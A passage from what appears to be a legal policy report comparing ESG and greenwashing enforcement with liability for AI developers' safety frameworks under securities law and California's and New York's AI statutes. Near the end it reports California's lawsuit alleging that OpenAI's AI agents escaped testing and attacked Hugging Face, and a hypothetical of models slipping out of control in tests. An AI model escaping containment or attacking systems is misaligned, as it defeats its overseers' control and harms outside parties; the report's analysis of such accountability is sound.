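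Vale's US-traded shares lost more than a quarter of their value after the collapse, according to the law firm Sidley's *SEC Announces $55.9 Million Settlement in First Action* (2023). In March 2023 the company agreed to pay $55.9 million, made up of a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in profits and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Sidley considered the $30.9 million unusually large for a disclosure case and could not tell how the SEC had calculated it.

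Of the SEC's ESG cases, the one against Vale most resembles a dispute over AI safety. Vale was selling its own securities, the risk was catastrophic, and the company made some of the alleged misstatements in voluntary reports. Sidley concluded that the SEC would examine such reports as well as required filings. An AI developer that doctored an outside laboratory's findings and then cited them in a Risk Report would be in much the same position as Vale. A developer that ran its tests honestly but misjudged the results would be in a far better position, because nothing would suggest that it intended to deceive.

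Most of the SEC's other ESG cases were against investment advisers, the firms that choose what a fund buys. Between 2018 and 2021, BNY Mellon's adviser told investors or implied that every investment in certain funds had passed an ESG quality review. The SEC (2022) found this was not always true. At one fund, 67 of 185 investments had no review score when the fund made them, according to Sustainable Investor's *US SEC fines BNY Mellon unit for ESG misstatements*. The adviser paid $1.5 million.

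Goldman Sachs Asset Management paid $4 million in November 2022 for not following its own procedures. Its staff were supposed to complete a questionnaire about each company before adding it to certain ESG portfolios. The SEC (2022) found that they completed many questionnaires after adding the companies and relied on older research, often done differently. One product had no written procedures for more than a year. The SEC did not charge Goldman with making a false statement, although Goldman had described its procedures to the funds' trustees and to intermediaries.

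DWS, the fund manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, advertised that ESG was in its "DNA" and that it followed specific policies for weighing ESG factors. From August 2018 until late 2021, it did not adequately carry out parts of those policies. The penalty for this was $19 million. The $25 million figure often given includes another $6 million for an unrelated failure to guard against money laundering, as the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) shows.

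WisdomTree had promised that three of its funds would exclude fossil fuel and tobacco companies "regardless of revenue measures," but the funds bought shares in companies that mined coal, distributed natural gas and sold tobacco. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Adviser for Failing to Adhere to Its Own Investment Criteria* (2025) explains that WisdomTree had bought screening data that identified only some of the companies it had promised to exclude. WisdomTree knew about the gaps and did not pay for better data. It settled for $4 million in October 2024.

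The following month Invesco paid $17.5 million over misleading statements to clients that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated." The figure included many index funds that did not consider ESG factors, and Invesco had no written definition of the term. Peters & Peters' *SEC fines Invesco Advisers US$17.5 million for Misleading Statements* adds that by late 2019 the firm had come to see ESG as commercially important. A developer that claimed to have "safety-tested" 90% of its models could run into the same trouble if it counted models it had not tested for safety, even if it had coined the term itself.

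Keurig, which makes single-serve coffee pods, wrote in its annual reports for 2019 and 2020 that tests with recycling facilities had confirmed that its pods could be "effectively recycled." The SEC (2024) found that Keurig had left out negative feedback from two of the largest US recycling companies, which had told it they doubted that collecting the pods from households was commercially feasible and did not intend to accept them. Keurig paid $1.5 million. An SEC official quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024) said that a company that addresses a subject in its annual report must give investors "the full picture on that issue."

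This was a half-truth, and an AI developer could easily publish a similar one. For example, it might report that one outside laboratory found its safeguards effective but omit that two others had broken through them.

### The rules behind the SEC's cases

| Company | Payment | Legal basis | Proof of intent required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vale | $55.9 million | Antifraud and reporting rules for companies that sell securities | For the most serious charges |
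| BNY Mellon's adviser | $1.5 million | Adviser and fund rules | No |
| Goldman Sachs Asset Management | $4 million | Adviser rule on written policies | No |
| DWS | $19 million | Adviser rules | No |
| Keurig | $1.5 million | Reporting rule for listed companies | No |
| WisdomTree | $4 million | Adviser and fund rules | No |
| Invesco | $17.5 million | Adviser rules | No |

Only the Vale case alleged that a company defrauded buyers of its own securities, as a Rule 10b-5 case against an AI developer would. The five advisers paid $46 million in total, less than Vale paid.

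Congress holds advisers to a stricter standard because they manage other people's money and owe their clients a duty of loyalty. The SEC can penalize an adviser for a careless misstatement. It can also penalize an adviser for failing to adopt or follow written policies, which is how it penalized Goldman for completing questionnaires late. Securities law has no equivalent requirement for AI developers. If a developer completed a safety assessment a week after releasing a model instead of before, the SEC could not allege fraud without a misleading statement about the assessment.

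The reporting rule used against Keurig is easier to apply to AI now that Anthropic and SpaceX have to file annual reports. It requires those reports to be accurate and complete enough not to mislead, and the SEC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. But Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented from the Keurig settlement because, according to BCLP's *SEC roasts Keurig for claims regarding recycling of K-Cup pods* (2024), the agency had not found the recycling statements material and had not charged Keurig under the antifraud rules. Her objection would be stronger if a developer were accused of misdescribing a minor safety test than if it were accused of hiding a dangerous result.

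All seven companies settled, so no court decided whether the SEC's reading of the law was right. A company facing a penalty of a few million dollars may pay it to avoid a longer and more expensive court case.

German prosecutors later went further than the SEC had against DWS. In April 2025 they fined it €25 million (about $27 million) over the same behavior, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). They objected to its claims that it was an ESG "leader" and that ESG was an "integral part" of its DNA. A US judge hearing a shareholder suit would probably dismiss both phrases as puffery. The prosecutors treated them as factual claims that the firm did not live up to, and based the fine on a "negligent infringement," as ESG Dive reported. An AI developer that sells securities in Germany may therefore have less freedom to boast about its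 safety culture than one that sells them only in the US.

### Goals without a plan

JBS, the world's largest meat producer, promised to be "net zero by 2040," meaning it would cut its greenhouse gas emissions as far as possible and offset the rest. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued its American subsidiary in February 2024, alleging that JBS had no viable plan to meet this goal and was preparing to increase production, which would raise its emissions. Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million* adds that JBS had not calculated its total emissions or determined whether the goal was technically or economically feasible.

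James brought the case to protect consumers. A New York court dismissed it in 2025 but gave her 90 days to file a revised complaint, according to Insurance Journal's *Meatpacker JBS to Pay $1.1 Million to Settle New York Climate Suit* (2025). JBS, which had sales of about $77 billion in 2024, settled that November for $1.1 million. The money will go to a Cornell University program to help New York farmers reduce emissions.

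The settlement also requires JBS to call its 2040 target a "goal" rather than a "commitment" or "pledge," according to ESG Dive, which noticed that the company's website now says "ambition." If JBS tells consumers that it is taking action, it must say what the action is. Anthropic voluntarily made a similar wording change in February 2026, when it described its new safety goals as "not hard commitments."

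Investors also had reason to care about JBS's promise, because in 2021 the company sold bonds whose interest rates depended on its climate performance. In January 2023 the campaign group Mighty Earth asked the SEC to investigate $3.2 billion of those bonds. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case. JBS listed its shares in New York in June 2025, while James's dispute with it was unresolved.

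Earth Island Institute, an environmental nonprofit, brought a consumer case against Coca-Cola in Washington, D.C., in 2021 over more detailed goals. The company had said it would make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use at least 50% recycled material in it by 2030. Earth Island argued that these goals, together with Coca-Cola's general statements about sustainability, misled shoppers about a company that produces enormous amounts of plastic waste. A trial judge dismissed the suit because the statements were aspirational.

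The D.C. Court of Appeals revived the lawsuit against Coca-Cola in August 2024. It held that an aspirational statement can mislead a reasonable consumer, and that a court should consider the overall impression a company's statements create instead of testing each one in isolation. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. It also depended on a local consumer law that lets nonprofits sue on the public's behalf and does not require proof of intent. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove intent and cannot sue on the public's behalf, and judges in securities cases usually examine statements one at a time.

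In October 2025 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 while it continued to expand oil and gas production. The court ordered the company to withdraw the claims. As in the JBS case, the problem was the contrast between a distant goal and the company's conduct at the time.

The leading investor case came from Australia. In 2021, the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group that owned shares in the gas producer Santos, sued the company under Australia's consumer law and its corporations law, which protects investors. Santos had said it had a clear and credible way to reach net zero by 2040, and had described natural gas as a clean fuel. ACCR described the case as the first in the world to challenge a company's "pathway to net zero."

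Justice Brigitte Markovic dismissed all of ACCR's claims against Santos on 17 February 2026 and ordered the group to pay the company's costs. *ACCR v Santos* (Turnbull, Button and colleagues, 2026) describes the judgment as subject to appeal. Under Australian law, a statement about the future is misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it, even if they sincerely believed it. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the judge gave weight to the process Santos had used to set its targets and to its warnings about uncertain technology, markets and regulation. She also considered who would read the statements and how those readers would understand them.

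Santos had done the kind of preparation that JBS allegedly skipped, which may explain much of the difference between the two cases. The audiences also differed, since investors reading a climate report can be expected to notice its stated assumptions, while shoppers usually see only an advertisement's headline.

The investors lost even though the Australian standard is easier for them to meet than Rule 10b-5, which requires at least recklessness. This suggests that an AI developer with a documented basis for its safety goals is fairly safe from fraud liability, even if it later misses those goals. Monash Lens' *Santos greenwashing case* criticizes the ruling for falling short on corporate accountability and predicts that the standard for such claims will rise over time.

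A developer that had done no analysis would be more exposed to liability under the reasoning in Omnicare, because investors would assume that it had some basis for its goal.

### Openly lowered targets

Several large companies have publicly weakened prominent environmental goals.

| Company | Earlier goal | Weaker goal | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019 | 25% less | February 2023 |
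| Shell | Cut the carbon intensity of its energy products by 20% by 2030 | 15% to 20% | March 2024 |
| Unilever | Halve its use of new plastic by 2025 | About 30% less by 2026 | April 2024 |
| Coca-Cola | Use at least 50% recycled material in packaging by 2030 | 35% to 40% by 2035 | December 2024 |

BP abandoned even the weaker goal in February 2025 and said it would increase production. Shell also dropped a separate target for 2035, citing uncertainty about how fast the world would move away from fossil fuels.

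No regulator or court appears to have penalized any of the four for announcing these changes. Shell faced major climate lawsuits in the same period, but they had other grounds and began before it weakened its targets. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, argued that Shell had a duty to cut its emissions, but in November 2024 an appeals court overturned the group's earlier victory. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, tried to sue Shell's directors in London over the adequacy of their climate strategy, but the High Court refused permission in 2023. Los Angeles County sued Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in October 2024 over their statements about recycling plastic, five weeks before Coca-Cola lowered its goals.

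Shareholders did punish BP through a vote on its chairman, Helge Lund. At the annual meeting in April 2025, about 24% of votes went against him, an unusually large protest, and some big investors complained that BP had not given them a vote on its new strategy. That pressure came from the rules on electing directors. Anthropic's outside shareholders could not apply it as easily, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

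The WisdomTree case offers more direct evidence that openness matters. The SEC penalized WisdomTree for the mismatch between its promise and its screening from March 2020 to November 2022, when the firm corrected its prospectuses to describe the data it was using. The funds could still hold some companies that the old promise would have excluded, but investors could now see how the screening worked. The SEC did not object to the new, weaker description.

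The Santos judgment supports the same conclusion. *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations* (Bednall, 2026) reports that the judge thought readers of a 20-year plan would expect the company to adapt it. If so, changing a long-range plan does not by itself contradict what the company told them. This reasoning applies well to safety frameworks, since all twelve that METR examined include provisions for updating them, but less well when a developer has told investors that a particular commitment will not change.

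These cases support the hypothesis that companies are held liable when their actions don't match their claims, and are seldom punished for retreating openly. But the lack of cases about lowered targets could have other explanations. Investors may have had no loss to sue over. BP's shares rose by about 8% on the day it softened its production goal, although it also reported record annual profits that day. Companies had also attached warnings to many of their original goals, which would have made those goals hard to challenge whether or not the companies retreated openly. And by the time BP abandoned its weaker goal in 2025, the SEC had largely stopped bringing ESG cases.

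A fairer comparison would include companies that lowered their targets in secret. These companies are hard to find unless a regulator or journalist exposes them, and those exposed are likely to be the worst offenders. The evidence therefore can't show how often companies secretly lower their targets without being punished.

Publicly weakening a goal could also help someone suing over the original one. Coca-Cola lowered its recycling goals about three months after the D.C. court revived Earth Island's lawsuit against it. The nonprofit could argue that the old goals had never been realistic, and Coca-Cola could answer that recycled plastic had proved scarcer than it expected. As with Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, the change alone would not show what the company believed when it set the goals.

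### Diversity pledges

In 2020 and 2021, shareholders also sued about a dozen US companies, including Facebook, Oracle, Gap and Qualcomm. They alleged that the companies had declared their commitment to diversity in documents sent to shareholders while their boards or senior managers remained mostly white. Most were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, and they relied largely on the rules about shareholder votes.

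Judges dismissed nearly all of the shareholder lawsuits over companies' diversity statements. A federal court in California held in March 2021 that Facebook's statements about building a diverse workforce were puffery or aspirations. Having few Black executives did not make it false for Facebook to say it valued diversity. An AI developer would have the same defense if it said it was "committed to safety" and then released a model that caused harm.

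However, some of the suits failed for reasons unrelated to the wording. Shareholders in a derivative suit usually have to ask the board to act first, or show that asking would be pointless, and many did neither. Gap won because its bylaws required such claims to go to a Delaware court, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023. Those dismissals are weak evidence of whether a court would find a more specific pledge misleading.

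A suit against Wells Fargo did better because the bank's pledge described a procedure. The bank told investors that for most jobs paying more than $100,000, at least half the candidates it interviewed would come from underrepresented groups. In 2022 The New York Times reported that managers had interviewed some of these candidates for jobs the managers had already promised to someone else. Investors sued, and the judge dismissed their first complaint in August 2023. They filed another with more evidence that the sham interviews were widespread, and she let the case proceed in July 2024.

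Wells Fargo could show that many of the interviews had taken place, so its claim may have been literally accurate. But investors would have assumed that the candidates had a chance of getting the job. A promise of safety testing could mislead in the same way. If a developer promised that outside experts would examine each model before release, and then invited them in after its executives had made a final decision to release it, the examination would take place but could not affect that decision.

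Investors have also sued over diversity programs they thought a company should have avoided or described more honestly. The retailer Target told shareholders that its board was monitoring social and political risks. After a boycott over its 2023 Pride merchandise hurt sales, investors alleged that the board had watched only for criticism that the company was doing too little. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in December 2024. An AI developer could face a similar complaint if it kept a costly safety pledge and falsely told investors that it had studied the commercial risks.

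### How far the comparison extends to AI

Some of the lessons apply to AI developers with little change. Vale's sustainability reports, like safety frameworks, were voluntary documents with many readers. A developer's claim that experts reviewed every model resembles BNY Mellon's claim that analysts reviewed every investment, and an investigator could check it the same way, by looking for missing reviews. A developer that publishes only its favorable test results resembles Keurig, which omitted the recyclers' doubts.

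But compliance with a safety framework is harder to measure than compliance with a climate pledge. Most large companies count their emissions in the same unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, and under a common international standard, so if a company promises to halve its emissions and they rise, anyone can see the failure. AI developers have no common unit of catastrophic risk. Each sets its own danger thresholds, chooses many of its own tests and decides how much uncertainty to tolerate, so two developers can test the same ability and reach different conclusions without either one lying.

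The difference matters less for claims about procedure, because checking whether a laboratory tested a model in May doesn't require a unit of risk. Invesco's case also shows that ESG terms can be just as vague, and that a regulator can still act when a company's own records contradict the figure it claimed.

Outside review of AI safety is also newer and less standardized than outside review of sustainability reports. Many large companies pay accountants or engineers to check parts of their sustainability reports, which creates a record that investors can use in court. Anthropic has promised yearly outside reviews and agreed to let METR assess its models' risks from inside the company, but an AI developer can still largely decide what outsiders see. Companies can also manipulate audits, as the SEC alleged Vale had done.

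The biggest difference between the ESG fund cases and AI safety pledges is why people invested. BNY Mellon, DWS and WisdomTree sold investments partly on the ESG claim itself. Someone who buys a fund because it excludes coal cares whether it holds coal, so the SEC had little trouble showing that the claim was important. Most people who buy shares in an AI developer want to share in its growth, and a promise about biological weapons may have little to do with their decision. Anthropic is closer to the ESG funds than its rivals are because it has built much of its reputation on caution, but it still sells shares in a whole company.

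A closer match would be a fund that advertised holding only AI developers with strong safety frameworks. If its manager never checked whether those developers followed their frameworks, the SEC could bring nearly the same case it brought against WisdomTree, without having to prove intent. However, the defendant would be the fund manager, and the developers would not have to pay anything.

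## How this pressure differs from a legal duty to give reasons

Shell gave a reason when it dropped its 2035 climate target, but Rule 10b-5 did not require one. Federal agencies, by contrast, must explain why they are reversing a rule, and a court can overturn the reversal if the explanation is missing or poor. California has imposed a weaker version of that duty on large AI developers since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

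### How agencies must explain a reversal

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to equip new cars with airbags or with seat belts that fasten automatically. The department's road safety agency withdrew the order in 1981, before it took effect. The agency no longer expected the order to save many lives, because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. Insurance companies sued to challenge the withdrawal.

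In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the agency because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and give "a satisfactory explanation for its action," and its lawyers can't defend a decision in court with reasons the agency didn't give. The Court sent the matter back to the agency, and in 1984 the department ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection after all, unless enough states passed seat belt laws.

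In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court set out how an agency must justify a change in policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then announced in 2004 that even one could be indecent. The Court upheld the change by five votes to four. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and must have good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that they are better than its reasons for the old one. The agency must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

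The reasons must also be genuine. In 2019 the Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it.

Anthropic would have had a harder time in February 2026 under these rules than it did under securities law. It acknowledged that it was dropping its general promise to pause and gave a serious argument about competition. But a judge applying State Farm might have asked why it didn't keep the promise until the situation it feared had arisen. The judge would probably also have wanted to know why the company removed nuclear and radiological risks.

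| | Agency that reverses a rule | Company under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | The reversal itself | A misleading statement connected with a purchase or sale of securities |
| Whom the reasons are for | The public and the courts | Investors |
| Standard for the reasons | Good and genuine | Not misleading |
| Silence about reasons | Not allowed | Usually allowed |
| Main remedy | A court can cancel the reversal | Damages or penalties, while the new policy stays in force |

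The difference in remedies matters most for safety. If investors win a fraud case over a developer's false explanation, the developer pays them but can keep the weaker policy. The audience also affects which reasons are acceptable. A developer that announces "we dropped this test because it would have cost us $3 billion in sales" gives investors an honest and useful explanation. A safety agency that gave lost sales as its only reason for ending a test would probably lose in court, because Congress told it to protect the public.

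### What California and New York require

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its duty to explain policy changes applies to large developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If they make a "material modification," they must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days."

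As in administrative law, the change itself triggers the duty, so the developer can't stay silent. But the legislature set a much lower standard for the reasons. It did not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), and according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no "particular standards for these disclosures." A developer that wrote only "we changed this rule to remain competitive" might therefore have complied. Nothing in the law requires a judge to ask whether the developer considered alternatives or allows a judge to restore the old version because the reasons were weak.

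The law also forbids any developer of such a model to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework." The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances."

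A developer must have acted both in good faith and reasonably to use this exception. Suppose an executive sincerely announces that an outside laboratory tested a model, without having read the laboratory's email declining the work. A court might find this careless but not reckless, in which case a claim under Rule 10b-5 would fail. California could still seek a penalty, because the mistake was honest but not reasonable.

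Developers may also remove text, including a justification, from the documents they publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Investors generally have at most five years to sue under Rule 10b-5, so the full text should still exist if they sue.

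The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it, according to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to a large developer that publishes no justification, breaks the ban on false statements or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." Rule 10b-5 has no equivalent penalty for failing to comply with a framework. If a developer's statutory framework promised a risk report every six months and the developer published none, California would not have to prove that the developer never meant to keep the promise.

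New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." Legislators then rewrote it to closely match California's law. The amended text from the New York State Senate contains nearly the same 30-day justification rule, ban on false statements, and exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

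New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But New York also created an office that can write detailed rules and consider additional publication requirements. The office might specify what a justification must contain, which would bring the state closer to the standard in State Farm.

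A developer may be able to avoid the duty to explain changes by keeping two policies. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's law, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If only the compliance document counts as the legally required framework, Anthropic did not have to justify its February revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, though it did explain the main change. The state could answer that the Responsible Scaling Policy also counts, because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." The ban on false statements covers both documents, because it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

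Developers might also argue that a law forcing them to give reasons violates their freedom of speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. But *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend another California law, which makes AI developers publish information about their training data. xAI, which challenged that law, is appealing. No court appears to have ruled on the justification rule in SB 53.

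### When investors read the justification

Investors can't sue under either state law. New York's legislature expressly ruled out private lawsuits, and California's legislature left the penalties to the attorney general. But investors can challenge a published justification under Rule 10b-5 if it is false or misleading and the other elements of fraud are present.

The invented developer in the earlier example ended outside testing for two reasons, a shortage of laboratories and $3 billion in lost sales. Its board acts on 1 June, so California's deadline is 1 July. On 20 June the finance chief tells shareholders that ending the tests will bring forward $3 billion in revenue. On 30 June the developer publishes a justification that mentions only the laboratory shortage and adds that "commercial considerations played no part."

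The developer now has two contradictory accounts of one decision. The attorney general could use the finance chief's remark to show that the justification was false. An investor who read only the justification could also cite the remark, but it would remain unclear whether the hidden motive was important enough to support a fraud claim. If the finance chief had also denied any commercial motive, the board's minutes would contradict both statements.

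A developer that publishes no justification breaks state law, but under the Macquarie decision its silence is a pure omission and does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 about statements. The duty to publish reasons therefore comes from state law, and securities law gives investors a remedy if the published reasons deceive them.

Most of the financial pressure may also come from securities law. The maximum California penalty for one violation is about 0.03% of the $3 billion in sales. If the developer were worth $500 billion and its share price fell 1% when investors learned that a justification was false, its shareholders would lose $5 billion. Only those who bought while the false justification was affecting the price could recover their losses, but their claims could still be far larger than the penalty.

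Investors have already used one company's reports to regulators in this way. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. Pao and colleagues explain that federal and state rules required Cruise to report what had happened, and that the full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let investors pursue key claims. The judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that the gaps between them were enough for investors to allege both falsity and scienter.

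The same court treated "fully driverless" and "Level 4 autonomy" differently. Investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true. An engineering standard defines "Level 4 autonomy", so the court could test Cruise's claims against that definition.

State AI laws provide similar definitions. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. Suppose a developer loses control of its models 30 times in tests without hurting anyone, then tells investors that it has had "no critical safety incidents." If none of the 30 cases meets another part of the definition, the claim may be literally true. Investors who didn't know the definition could still argue that the claim was a half-truth. The developer could avoid this problem by disclosing the 30 cases.

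The laws also create evidence about what executives knew. A large developer in California must let employees who work on severe risks report concerns anonymously, and must generally share those reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Pao and colleagues warn that investors could use similar reports under a new Connecticut law to argue that a company knew its public statements about its risks were false.

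California's law partly fills the gap in federal protection for whistleblowers at private companies. It protects a safety researcher who tells a manager that the company has made a false statement about catastrophic risk, if the researcher has reasonable cause to believe it. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who discovered the same false statement would have to rely on other laws. New York's amended act has no comparable section.

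### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face. He brought claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, and part of the unfair competition claim concerns what OpenAI told people about its safeguards.

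The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development. OpenAI allegedly claimed to monitor its models robustly and to test them in environments secure enough to keep them from escaping and causing damage, claims the complaint calls "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public." OpenAI also allegedly told the public that it ran experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight."

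California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of not implementing the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

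These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI could also argue that a word such as "robust" is puffery, a defense in consumer law too. The number of incidents is easier to check, but its significance depends on whether OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list.

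The state's attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI without an investor, even though OpenAI's shares are not listed. The attorney general has to show that a practice was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive or that anyone relied on its words or lost money. An investor who bought shares privately could use the state's evidence, but would still have to prove recklessness, reliance and loss.

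The remedies are also broader. California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total can grow quickly because a court may count a misleading statement as a separate violation each time the public received it. In 2022, under the same law and a related false advertising law, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

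If California won only on its claim that OpenAI's statements were misleading, the win would not give it a legal basis to demand reasons for every future change in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI could respond by improving its monitoring or by claiming less about it.

### The rule for codes of ethics

Securities law does require companies to promptly disclose changes to one kind of internal policy, the code of ethics for top executives. In 1999 the board of the energy company Enron set aside its code of conduct so that the finance chief could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The partnerships helped hide Enron's losses before it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 by ordering the SEC to make listed companies disclose changes to, and waivers of, the code of ethics for their senior financial officers. The SEC extended the requirement to chief executives.

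The requirement is now Item 5.05 of the SEC's *Form 8-K*. The SEC has made clear that the form's usual deadline of four business days still applies if a company posts the disclosure on its website instead of filing it. The company must disclose the date and nature of the change and, if it granted a waiver, name the officer who received it.

Item 5.05 also covers an implicit waiver, which occurs when an executive learns of a serious departure from the code and the company does not act within a reasonable time. A similar rule would be useful for safety frameworks. If a developer released a model without a required test and its chief executive knew but did nothing, the company would have to disclose that it had in effect suspended its own policy.

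As written, Item 5.05 does not cover safety frameworks. It applies to a company's code of ethics, meaning standards meant to deter wrongdoing by senior officers and promote honest conduct, accurate disclosure and obedience to the law. A listed developer could voluntarily bring part of its framework within the rule by adding to its code a requirement that officers follow the framework. Letting the chief executive skip a required test might then be a waiver that the company has to disclose. Removing the test from the framework might not require disclosure, because the code itself would stay the same.

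The SEC could instead add a new item to Form 8-K for safety frameworks, as it did for cybersecurity incidents in 2023 without a specific order from Congress. Investors would learn of a change within four business days, while state law allows up to 30 days. But the rule would not apply to OpenAI while it remains private, and a rule modeled on Item 5.05 would require notice of the change but not the reasons for it.

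Requiring developers to give their reasons would be legally riskier for the SEC. In 2023 it adopted a rule that required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued. The Fifth Circuit held that requiring reasons did not violate the companies' freedom of speech. But it struck down the rule that December because the SEC had not properly answered objections or assessed the rule's benefits. A rule on safety frameworks would have to meet the same standard, so the SEC would need evidence that investors benefit from knowing why a developer changed its policy.

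## Whether the risk of liability produces explanations or vaguer promises

A new SEC rule on safety frameworks would matter less if the threat of lawsuits already made developers explain changes to those frameworks. That threat is hard to measure because no investor appears to have sued an AI developer over such a change. A developer's lawyers have to use suits over other claims about AI to estimate the risk.

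### How often investors sue over AI

Investor suits over AI have multiplied since 2023. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) lists 7 in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counts 18 in the same six months. The totals differ because each consultancy has to decide how large a part AI must play for a suit to be included.

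CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) covers a broader range of suits and counts 87 between 2021 and March 2026. It also sorts them by what the investors complained about, and most fall under more than one heading.

| Subject of the complaint | Suits, out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Demand for AI products, or revenue from them | 67 |
| Exaggerated AI capabilities | 37 |
| Hidden limitations or failures | 25 |
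| Inadequate warnings about AI risks | 24 |
| AI research and investment | 19 |
| False claims about testing | 7 |
| Hidden costs | 6 |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 1 |

None of the headings covers safety policy, and the closest is false claims about testing. In one of those seven suits, investors in Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners, alleged that the public version of an outside report on the scanners differed from the version Evolv received privately, and that Evolv had helped shape the public version without disclosing it. A developer that edited an outside laboratory's findings before publishing them could face a similar complaint.

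A few suits have concerned physical safety, mainly of self-driving vehicles. TuSimple, which was developing self-driving trucks, agreed to pay an unusually large settlement of $189 million to investors who accused it of overstating its commitment to safety and rushing its tests to beat more careful competitors. They also accused it of hiding its dealings with a company that one of its founders had set up, so the safety claims account for only part of the sum.

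Most AI settlements are far smaller. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta) reports eight settlements by the end of January 2026, with a median of about $4 million. TuSimple's settlement accounts for more than 70% of their total value. For all securities class actions, NERA puts the median settlement at $18 million in the first half of 2026.

Many suits are dismissed early. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examines nine rulings on AI suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and in all nine the judge dismissed some or all of the claims. One dismissed claim challenged the statement that Cruise's driverless cars were "safer than a human driver." The investors had described erratic driving but had not shown that people drive any better. Similarly, an investor who challenged a developer's claim that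 its models were safer than its rivals' would need test results for the rivals' models too.
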